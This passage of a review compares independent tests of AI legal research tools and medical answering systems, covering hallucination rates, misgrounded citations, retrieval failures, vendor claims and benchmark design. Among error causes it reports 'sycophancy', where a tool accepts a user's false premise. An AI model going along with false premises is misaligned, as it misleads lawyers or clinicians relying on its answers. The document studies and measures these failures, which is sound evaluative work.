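The most contestable choice was to count misgrounded answers as hallucinations, since they state the law correctly. Magesh and colleagues reply that under a narrower definition, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be "hallucination-free". Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's plain-language summary, argues that a misgrounded citation may be worse than an invented case, because a lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to discover that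 it does not support the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) takes the same position and lists what has to match before an authority supports a claim, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings.

The headline rates combine false statements of law with true statements that have a bad citation. I think this is right for lawyers, who need an authority they can put in front of a judge, but it groups false statements with errors that a lawyer can often repair by finding a better case. The researchers concede that even an overruled case may be a useful place to start.

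### Fewer hallucinations, fewer answers

The counts below come from the study's appendix. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
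| GPT-4 without documents | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

(The paper's text gives Ask Practical Law AI 19% accurate and 62% incomplete, apparently from before a final check of the grades.)

All three legal tools hallucinated on fewer queries than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI answered more queries accurately. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without documents. With documents, the hallucination rate was ten percentage points lower and the rate of incomplete answers was 17 points higher. Accuracy was six points lower, a gap small enough to be chance on 202 queries. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge, which pushed it towards answering, and Westlaw's own instructions are secret.

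Documents helped most on topics that a model had learned poorly in training. On 19 questions about legal points that divide the federal appeals courts, GPT-4 hallucinated 12 times, Westlaw's tool six times and Lexis+ AI three times. On 20 questions about well-established rules such as fair use, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Lexis+ AI never, but Westlaw's tool did so nine times. With so few questions, the individual counts are unreliable. Even so, a model that had very probably learned the rules in training did worse on them inside a research product.

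A grounded system should have an advantage on the ten questions about the year of a decision, but GPT-4 got eight right from memory, while Lexis+ AI got seven and Westlaw's tool got none. Nine of the Westlaw tool's answers were graded incomplete and one hallucinated. A search that looks for text similar to the question may return passages about a case without the record that gives its date, but nobody outside the company could check whether this happened.

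Westlaw's high rate comes partly from the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. By a rough calculation, if errors occurred evenly across words, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate among complete answers from 21% to about 31%. The rate for Westlaw's tool was 44%, so length would explain less than half of the gap.

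Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest collection and gave incomplete answers most often. It gave no complete answers to the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, presumably because articles about legal practice seldom discuss that. It hallucinated on 17% of all queries, the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left so many unanswered. When it did give a complete answer, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4. Its complete answers were more than twice as likely as those from Lexis+ AI to be wrong or misgrounded.

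Expert editing did not prevent these errors, because the articles were often right and the answers misreported them. Asked about abortion law, the tool applied the overruled "undue burden" standard and cited three articles that discuss the overruling, one of which has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Another answer said that a person under a domestic-violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The cited article said that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. (The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, so a grader using the law of that summer might have marked the same answer differently.)

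### Search errors and reading errors

Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, but not the excerpts the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared the list with the answer and inferred what had contributed to each hallucination, using four labels.

"Naive retrieval" means that the search missed the most relevant sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, and it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, but the tool would have had to do some legal analysis before searching to identify it.

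"Inapplicable authority" means that the answer used a document that doesn't apply, such as one from the wrong court or under the wrong statute. Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. This label can cover both retrieval errors and misreadings, as defined earlier. The excerpt may have lacked the information that the case was about tax, or the model may have failed to use it. A "reasoning error" is closer to a plain misreading. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. "Sycophancy" means accepting a user's false premise.

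The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The figures in brackets express these shares as percentages of all 202 queries.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 0.47 (8%) | 0.20 (7%) | 0.34 (6%) |
| Inapplicable authority | 0.38 (6%) | 0.23 (7%) | 0.34 (6%) |
| Reasoning error | 0.28 (5%) | 0.61 (20%) | 0.49 (8%) |
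| Sycophancy | 0.06 (1%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.03 (under 1%) |

The columns add up to more than 1 because a faulty answer could have several causes. The converted figures show almost no difference in search between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, although the shares alone suggest that Lexis+ AI's search was worse. The tools differed mainly in reasoning errors, which affected about 20% of Westlaw's answers and 5% of Lexis+ AI's. The table leaves out failed searches that ended in an incomplete answer, so it isn't enough to judge how good each search was.

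The tools had little trouble with false premises. One query contained the false premise that a six-year time limit applied to a type of whistleblower claim. Lexis+ AI explained that Congress had since amended the law, and it cited the new section.

### Two errors in detail

*Robers v. United States* is a 2014 Supreme Court decision about how much someone who obtained a loan by fraud must repay. The law subtracts any part of the lost property that the lender gets back. Suppose a bank lends $200,000, takes the borrower's house when it is worth $150,000, and later sells it for $110,000. The borrower owes $50,000 if receiving the house counts as getting back part of the loan, or $90,000 if only the money from the sale counts. The Court held that the lost property is the money lent, so the house does not count.

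Westlaw's tool reversed the holding in *Robers*, answering that the case had established that a lender who receives the collateral has received "any part" of the loan back. The search had found a real, relevant case that remains good law, but the answer misstated it. Opinions usually set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and that passage can read much like a statement of the rule. The study found several such reversals, including one in which Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional when the court had rejected that argument.

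The second error concerns whether police may search a car for identification papers when the driver can't produce any. An older California decision, *In re Arturo D.*, allowed a limited search without a warrant, but the California Supreme Court overruled it on this point in *People v. Lopez*. Lexis+ AI described such a search as reasonable, named *Arturo D.* as the authority, and cited *Lopez*.

The tool retrieved *Lopez*, the best possible document, but took the abandoned rule from it. An opinion that overrules a case has to describe that case, so the text of *Lopez* may well have supported the sentence "the court upheld the search in *Arturo D.*" A defence lawyer who relied on the answer might have told a client that an unlawful search was lawful.

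Lawyers can spot overruled cases with a citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision. Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. It would not have helped here, because the cited case did the overruling.

Filtering by flag can also create a problem. In the answers Magesh and colleagues graded, Westlaw's tool never cited a red-flagged case, but it sometimes repeated statements from such cases without citing them. One query concerned the "equity clean-up doctrine", which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide the related legal claims. The tool gave the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared in a Missouri appeals decision among the search results below the answer, and the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled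 that decision on this issue.

The researchers suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and suppressed the flagged ones, but they could not confirm this from outside. If they are right, the filter kept the claim but removed its link and the red flag that would have warned the user, so every citation left in the answer would pass a check.

### The vendors' claims and objections

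In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers claimed that grounding eliminated or nearly eliminated hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". According to Magesh and colleagues, none of these companies had published evidence for the claims.

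The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into primary law, "which is not its intended use". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that comparing the tool with Lexis+ AI was unfair. This objection is a good reason not to treat the 63% rate of incomplete answers as a fault in the software. But the researchers had asked Thomson Reuters for access to Westlaw's tool three times, and the company had refused. After the first version came out, Thomson Reuters granted access and called Westlaw's tool the right one for the work. The researchers ran the same queries on it within days, and it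 hallucinated on nearly twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI had.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", without giving a figure, and that a new version released in late April fixed many of the problems. The researchers finished their Lexis+ AI queries on April 22 and accept that their results do not cover the later version. LexisNexis also said that a link under a citation means the user can open and review the document. On that reading, the promise of hallucination-free linked citations means only that the cited document exists, and the user has to check whether it supports the answer. The *Arturo D.* answer would be consistent with that promise. LexisNexis publicized the study's other findings in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

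Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, gave the most specific reply in June 2024. Dahn reported an accuracy of about 90% in internal tests that used hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

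Magesh and colleagues respond that they chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers need to research, and because vendors had claimed to have solved the problem in general. They say they did not mean to estimate the error rate in everyday use, which depends on what customers ask, and only the vendors know that.

That is a fair defence of the study, but the study's counts suggest that the mix of questions can't alone explain the gap between 42% and 90%. Leaving out the questions least like ordinary research, which are those with false premises and those about plain facts, raises the accuracy of Westlaw's tool only from 42% to 45%, and raises its hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The tool's best accuracy on any question type with at least ten queries was 70%. For it to reach 90%, either customers must ask much easier questions than any type in the study, or the company's graders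 must have been more lenient. Dahn's post does not define an accurate answer, and a grader who overlooked immaterial mistakes and imperfect citations would pass many answers that the study's graders did not count as accurate.

Dahn also argued that customers can usually spot an inaccurate answer quickly by following its references and using KeyCite. This works when the answer cites an overruled case, but it would not catch the *Robers* error, because nothing is wrong with the case itself and the lawyer has to read the opinion to find the error. Dahn (2024) also argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that "errors" is a better word than "hallucinations", which people often take to mean only fabrication. The two sides are close on this point, since the researchers also complained that vendors used "hallucination" inconsistently, and most of the errors they describe are not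 fabrications.

### Tests since 2024

Later tests have mostly examined other products or tasks. At a meeting in February 2025, three law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI, from the publisher vLex. LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that all three tools handled basic questions competently, with occasional inconsistencies. The librarians used three research scenarios, far too few to estimate an error rate.

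Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vincent AI and a smaller product called Oliver. The seven tasks included summarizing documents and extracting data from them, but not general legal research. Harvey and CoCounsel scored highest, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*, which also notes that LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the test.

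In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested legal research using 200 questions on US law contributed by law firms. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The four AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their answers were shorter and omitted points that the model answers contained.

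On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the test compared curated legal databases with the open web. The legal products were also weak on recent events. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT found two of the three states, though it cited only an article, while none of the legal products found Colorado, which had just repealed its law.

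These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of right answers. An answer could earn one point out of three for accuracy even if its errors cast doubt on its reliability. An answer whose citations included superseded law could still earn two points out of three for sources, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have called it misgrounded. ChatGPT also earned partial credit by answering from memory when it could not find the source, which a product that answers only from its documents would not do.

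Benchmark results depend on which vendors take part as well as on how the answers are scored. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval, lets vendors withdraw before publication, and has a customer relationship with at least one participant. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex joined but withdrew before publication. Vendors that expect a poor score have good reason to stay out, so the published average probably overstates how well products across the market perform.

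*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, is the most demanding test so far. It tested 13 general-purpose models rather than commercial legal products, and gave them tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Practising lawyers wrote 413 questions and, for each, an average of nine criteria that a correct answer has to meet. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its citations led to the authorities it named.

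With search tools, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, and the average was 27.2%. Without the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 8.7%. Every model with tools beat every model without them. Across the 13 models, removing the tools lowered the pass rate by an average of 22.5 points and the partial-credit score by 25.6 points. Models could still produce much of a good answer from memory, but seldom a complete one. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the available partial credit without tools, compared with 85.4% with them.

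One question in the test concerned a haulage company that had leased two refrigerated trailers and wanted to stop paying when the compressors failed. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it missed one criterion, although it cited eight valid authorities. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but failed because it cited nothing. Over the whole test, only 4.3% of runs met all the criteria and failed on sources alone. This figure does not measure how often citations were wrong, because it excludes answers that had already failed on substance, and the check was only whether a link led to the named authority.

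Questions that required models to reconcile several authorities, including conflicting ones, had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, with a pass rate of 28.7%. This is a little surprising after the *Arturo D.* error. Newer models may be better at detecting that a court has changed its position, or the questions may have prompted them to check by stating the date to answer for. A judge model graded the answers, and its grades for whole answers matched the majority of a panel of lawyers 86.7% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

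The three tests define success too differently for their top scores (65%, 78% and 42.9%) to show whether legal AI improved or got worse.

| | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | Drozdov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, GPT-4 | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | 13 general models with search tools |
| When | March–May 2024 | July 2025 | models released February–June 2026 |
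| Answer omits a required point | can still be accurate | loses some points | fails |
| Answer contains a minor false statement | hallucinated | loses some points | fails only if it breaks a criterion |
| Answer cites superseded law | hallucinated | loses some points | fails if a required authority is missing |
| Best result | 65% accurate | 78% of points | 42.9% passed |

There appear to be no independent figures on legal research for the products that most large firms would consider today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the 2024 study covers neither CoCounsel nor LexisNexis' newer assistant, Protégé. CoCounsel and Harvey have independent scores from February 2025, but for other tasks. CoCounsel's scores also describe an older product, because according to Thomson Reuters (2026), CoCounsel Legal has since had "a complete rebuild", which launched in the United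 States in August 2026.

Vendors have published some tests of their own. Two are evaluations by Thomson Reuters of its in-house language model, Thomson, so neither is independent. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that Thomson gave more complete and better-sourced answers than leading general models with web access on 53 research queries by the company's own experts. Only Thomson could search Westlaw. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a larger comparison in which legal and other experts worked through 3,035 tasks. To estimate how much the legal data and tools contributed, the company also tested the model without its legal tools, leaving it only a search of Reuters news. That estimate is rough because the competing models could still search the wider web.

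Large law firms run private trials, but these may not produce figures either. Stanford HAI notes that the firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work. Court cases show only that errors still get through. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other answers from such tools were right or wrong.

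## What have tests of medical tools found?

Researchers in medicine have measured how many statements in an answer are supported by its sources and how many of the retrieved passages were useful. Nobody outside the companies could measure either for the legal products. No published study appears to have measured both for a product that doctors use.

### Checking every statement against its sources

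Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their software, SourceCheckup, checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not support, and some statements contradicted the sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o searched the open web rather than a curated collection, so these figures are not error rates for a tool that answers from clinical guidelines.

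A preprint of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers five earlier models. GPT-4 wrote a question based on a page from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) or Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. The model being tested answered the question and listed links to its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into single statements, so a sentence giving the rate of an iron disorder in men and in women became two statements. Software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page.

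A statement passed if any page linked in the answer supported it, so a link attached to the wrong sentence did not count against the model. The test did not measure whether the statements were correct.

Three doctors labelled 284 of the pairs, and GPT-4 matched their majority view on 88%. The preprint compares this with the doctors' 85% agreement with one another, but a majority view is usually easier to match than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81–88% of pairs, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (83–88%). Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported in the answers written with web search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

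| Model (January 2024) | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search reduced the share of GPT-4's links that were invented from three in ten to almost none. It also reduced the share of working links that supported nothing in the answer from 44% to 4%. But GPT-4 wrote longer answers when it could search, averaging 6.2 statements instead of 4.2, so the number of unsupported statements per answer fell only from about 2.4 to 1.9. Checking only whether the links worked would therefore have overstated the improvement.

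Many of the unsupported statements had no link to check. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements, and only about 13% of statements in the answers with links lacked support. A missing link is easier to notice than a false claim linked to a real source. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), GPT-4 with search stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and it linked to a paper on those criteria that had concluded the opposite.

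Support also depended on the type of question. With search, GPT-4 fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to those from Reddit. One page can often answer a question written from a patient fact sheet, while a forum question may need several sources or have no agreed answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on both types.

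### Searching the medical literature

A curated medical collection can be too large to search well. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) assembled one from 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, guidelines from nine organizations, and Wikipedia. This mix makes it less selective than a publisher's database. They surveyed 35 published medical systems and copied the usual design, which searches once with the user's question and puts the best 16 passages in the prompt.

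GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each answered 200 questions with and without the passages. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Expert answers yielded 1,924 "must-have" facts, and a passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. Nine medical students judged the passages and citations. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had received passages. The two groups made 80,482 judgments in total.

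Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved was relevant. Together, the passages for a question covered an average of 40.7% of its must-have facts. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

GPT-4o also cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant, but those citations were not necessarily wrong. A passage may support the sentence that cites it without containing any of the must-have facts, and the students did not check individual sentences.

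Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o invented between 1% and 2% of all its references and Llama about 27%. Even with 16 real passages in its prompt, a small model can evidently invent sources when the software lets it write references freely.

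The passages did not make the answers more accurate. GPT-4o's share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68.0% without the passages to 62.0% with them, a difference of 12 answers in 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The graders agreed only moderately on what was factual (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these results are better evidence that the passages failed to help than that they did harm.

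Omissions were more clearly linked to whether the search found the evidence and the model cited it. When the search found the evidence for a must-have fact and GPT-4o cited it, the model's coverage of such facts rose from 63.7% without passages to 66.8% with them. When GPT-4o had the evidence in its prompt but did not cite it, coverage fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. When the search missed the evidence, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. The models apparently left out facts that they would have supplied from memory without the passages. Such omissions are hard to catch because the answers still read well and have references.

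GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage, compared with 97.1% when they cited a relevant one. For Llama, the figures were 85.3% and 94.0%. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, an irrelevant citation was only a weak sign that the statement was false, and its main effect was to make the answer harder for a doctor to verify.

### Better search and stronger models

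Kim and colleagues then changed the design in two ways. The model first answered from memory, and the software searched with that answer instead of the question, because an answer is more likely to name the diagnoses and drugs that useful passages discuss. A small model trained on the students' judgments then filtered out passages that looked irrelevant. On five sets of medical questions, all nine models tested were more accurate with this design than with the usual one.

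The improved design was not always better than using no documents. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did best without documents. The usual design lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on the question sets and by 5.0 points on cases from JAMA's Clinical Challenge series. The improved design lowered it by 1.0 point on each, though the loss on the question sets could be due to chance. Searching with a guess can also miss evidence when the guess is wrong. In one case about a child, the model first suspected parvovirus B19, so the search looked for material on parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

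Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models may already know most of what is in textbooks and on exams, in which case irrelevant passages can only distract them. They also point out that their tests seldom include information a model could not have learned, such as a recent guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. Grounded medical tools are built mainly to use such information, so the losses for GPT-5.4 do not show that these tools are pointless.

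### Guidelines for one specialty

Grounding helped much more when the questions came from specific guidelines. For *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines, and neurologists graded the answers against those guidelines. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly without the guidelines and 87% with them. Seriously wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. Conditions were close to ideal, because the collection contained only the 13 documents behind the questions. Even so, the grounded system did worse on questions that described a patient (82% correct) than on knowledge questions (92%). The researchers suspect that patient descriptions share less wording with the guidelines, which makes the right passage harder to find.

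The share of answers with an invented source fell from 42% to 14%. The rater accepted a reference only if every bibliographic detail was right, so some of the "invented" sources were probably real papers with errors in the reference. A different system, which searched the open web, invented a source in only one of 520 answers. It answered just 67% of the questions correctly, though, so a tool can cite real sources almost every time and still often be wrong or inaccurate. This system ran on another model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the web as a source.

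Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison of the open web with a selected source in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. They asked three search assistants from the company Perplexity the same 130 questions, first searching the whole web and then searching only the Academy's website and its journals' site. The table shows the share of correct answers in both studies.

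| System | Unrestricted | Neurology sources only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% (no documents) | 87% (the 13 guidelines) |
| Sonar | 60% (open web) | 78% (two websites) |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% (open web) | 88% (two websites) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% (open web) | 89% (two websites) |

Restricting searches to official guidelines helped all three assistants, and Sonar, the weakest, improved the most. Its rate of wrong answers fell by about a third from 11.7%. The two stronger assistants gave fewer incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers, but their rate of wrong answers hardly changed. A user who knew about the restriction might trust these two assistants more, but would get seriously wrong answers about as often as before.

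The test also favoured the restricted search, because its questions and grading standard came from the guidelines on those two websites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the test with European guidelines as the source. If the European guidelines gave different advice, a tool could report them accurately and still lose marks on the original test.

### What tests of OpenEvidence leave out

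OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, answers from an index of peer-reviewed medical literature. It scored 82% on the neurology questions, between the open and restricted versions of the two stronger Perplexity assistants, although its search was not limited to the sites where the answers were. (In that study it returned identical answers to repeated questions, so its score reflects 130 answers instead of 520.)

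OpenEvidence appears to invent almost no references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They found attribution errors in three abstracts but did not test whether the references support the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, also reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations but that its accuracy varied on complex cases.

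Two comparisons published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8 in 38.1% of comparisons, to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.6% and to GPT-5.5 in 45.0%. Many comparisons were ties, and OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by an average of 24.7 percentage points across the other models.

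The physicians worked in the same specialties as the questions, a strength few such studies have. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company generated and emailed the surveys. The lead was smaller but still present among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on questions from the HealthBench benchmark.

The source ratings warrant more caution than the accuracy ratings. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, but physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. The result was similar for a smaller group who did see the citations. The median physician submitted a comparison in 127 seconds, which is too short to open and read the papers cited in two answers. On verifiability, agreement between physicians was barely better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09). These ratings show which answers looked well sourced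 to a specialist, and the gambling answer might have looked well sourced too.

The other comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* and favoured the general models. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool on licensing-exam questions, open-ended medical conversations and real questions from physicians. In a news report by JMIR, a medical publisher, OpenEvidence claimed that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education and had no part in the study, acknowledged its limitations but considered it in line with much of the evaluation literature.

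In the exam portion of that study, Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. Exam questions supply the relevant facts about the patient, and multiple-choice questions also include the correct answer among the options. The scores do not measure whether a tool would have mentioned a contraindication, whether its explanation was right, or whether its citations supported that explanation. With the improved design, Llama answered more of the JAMA cases correctly, but in a subset that experts examined, 36.3% of the passages it cited were still irrelevant. The neurologists also saw a tool recommend the right dose of folic acid, which an exam would have marked correct, and then falsely claim that the epilepsy guidelines do not cover the subject.

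*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes a test of a system that answers questions from the hospital records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two reviewers divided 96 answers between them, half of which matched the experts' answers. For each answer, the reviewer rated whether the cited documents justified it, regardless of whether it was right. If they did not, the reviewer looked for a better document among those the system had retrieved but not cited.

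### Errors typical of medicine

Most of these tests check whether a source exists or whether an answer is right. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a real source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the person asking, because of its date, its study design or the population it covers. Medical answers often go wrong on these points. The studies describe such errors but do not count how often each occurs, so the errors cannot be ranked by frequency.

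**Superseded guidelines.** Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki found that grounded systems sometimes repeated outdated dosage thresholds from a retrieved document or merged contradictory guidelines. In one answer, the system correctly identified valproate as the epilepsy drug most likely to cause birth defects, but added outdated advice about folic acid. Such an answer may pass a check of whether the documents support it, as the answer from the replaced leave policy may. Grounding can also prevent this error, because a model working from memory may not have learned the latest guideline. GPT-4o's accuracy from memory tended to drop on the newer neurology guidelines, while the system with web search did better on them.

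**The wrong patient group.** A recommendation for adults may be current and well supported but unsafe for a child, and a treatment that is standard in one country may be unavailable in another. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions, stating their institution and location each time. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the answers fitted management guidelines better for searches from the United States than for searches from elsewhere. The study was small, and the clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the paper. Still, a collection dominated by American literature may lack the local guideline that a doctor in Kenya or Uruguay is more likely to need.

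**Lost qualifiers.** A dose is safe only for a particular drug, device, route or patient, and a summary can give the dose without saying what it applies to. Stanford HAI describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. The dose may well be right for the older monophasic machine, but a doctor could not confirm it from that source. Systems can also omit legal qualifiers. In the neurology study, a grounded system found the right guideline and recommended the right treatment, but left out the guideline's warning that the use was off-label, meaning outside the drug's official approval.

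AI systems can cite weak studies as if they were strong evidence. GPT-4o told a patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. Kim and colleagues traced the figure to a cited study that had used 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug. The study did not compare the safety of different doses, so it could not show that any dose was safest. A reader who opened the paper would find the 400 mg dose in it, and would notice the error only by understanding what the study was designed to measure.

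The usual measures of source quality do not detect this. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues classed peer-reviewed papers and official guidelines together as "professional", and the ibuprofen study would probably have counted as professional. Lotan and colleagues reported that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and high-impact, but a well-known journal can publish a small preliminary study.

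Ignoring weak evidence can also lead to a wrong answer. *Battle of the Bots* compared 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. One question was about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The guideline names smoking, based on unanimous expert opinion but low-level evidence. Most of the tools chose better-known risks such as diabetes. A useful answer would have included the recommendation and a caution that its evidence was weak.

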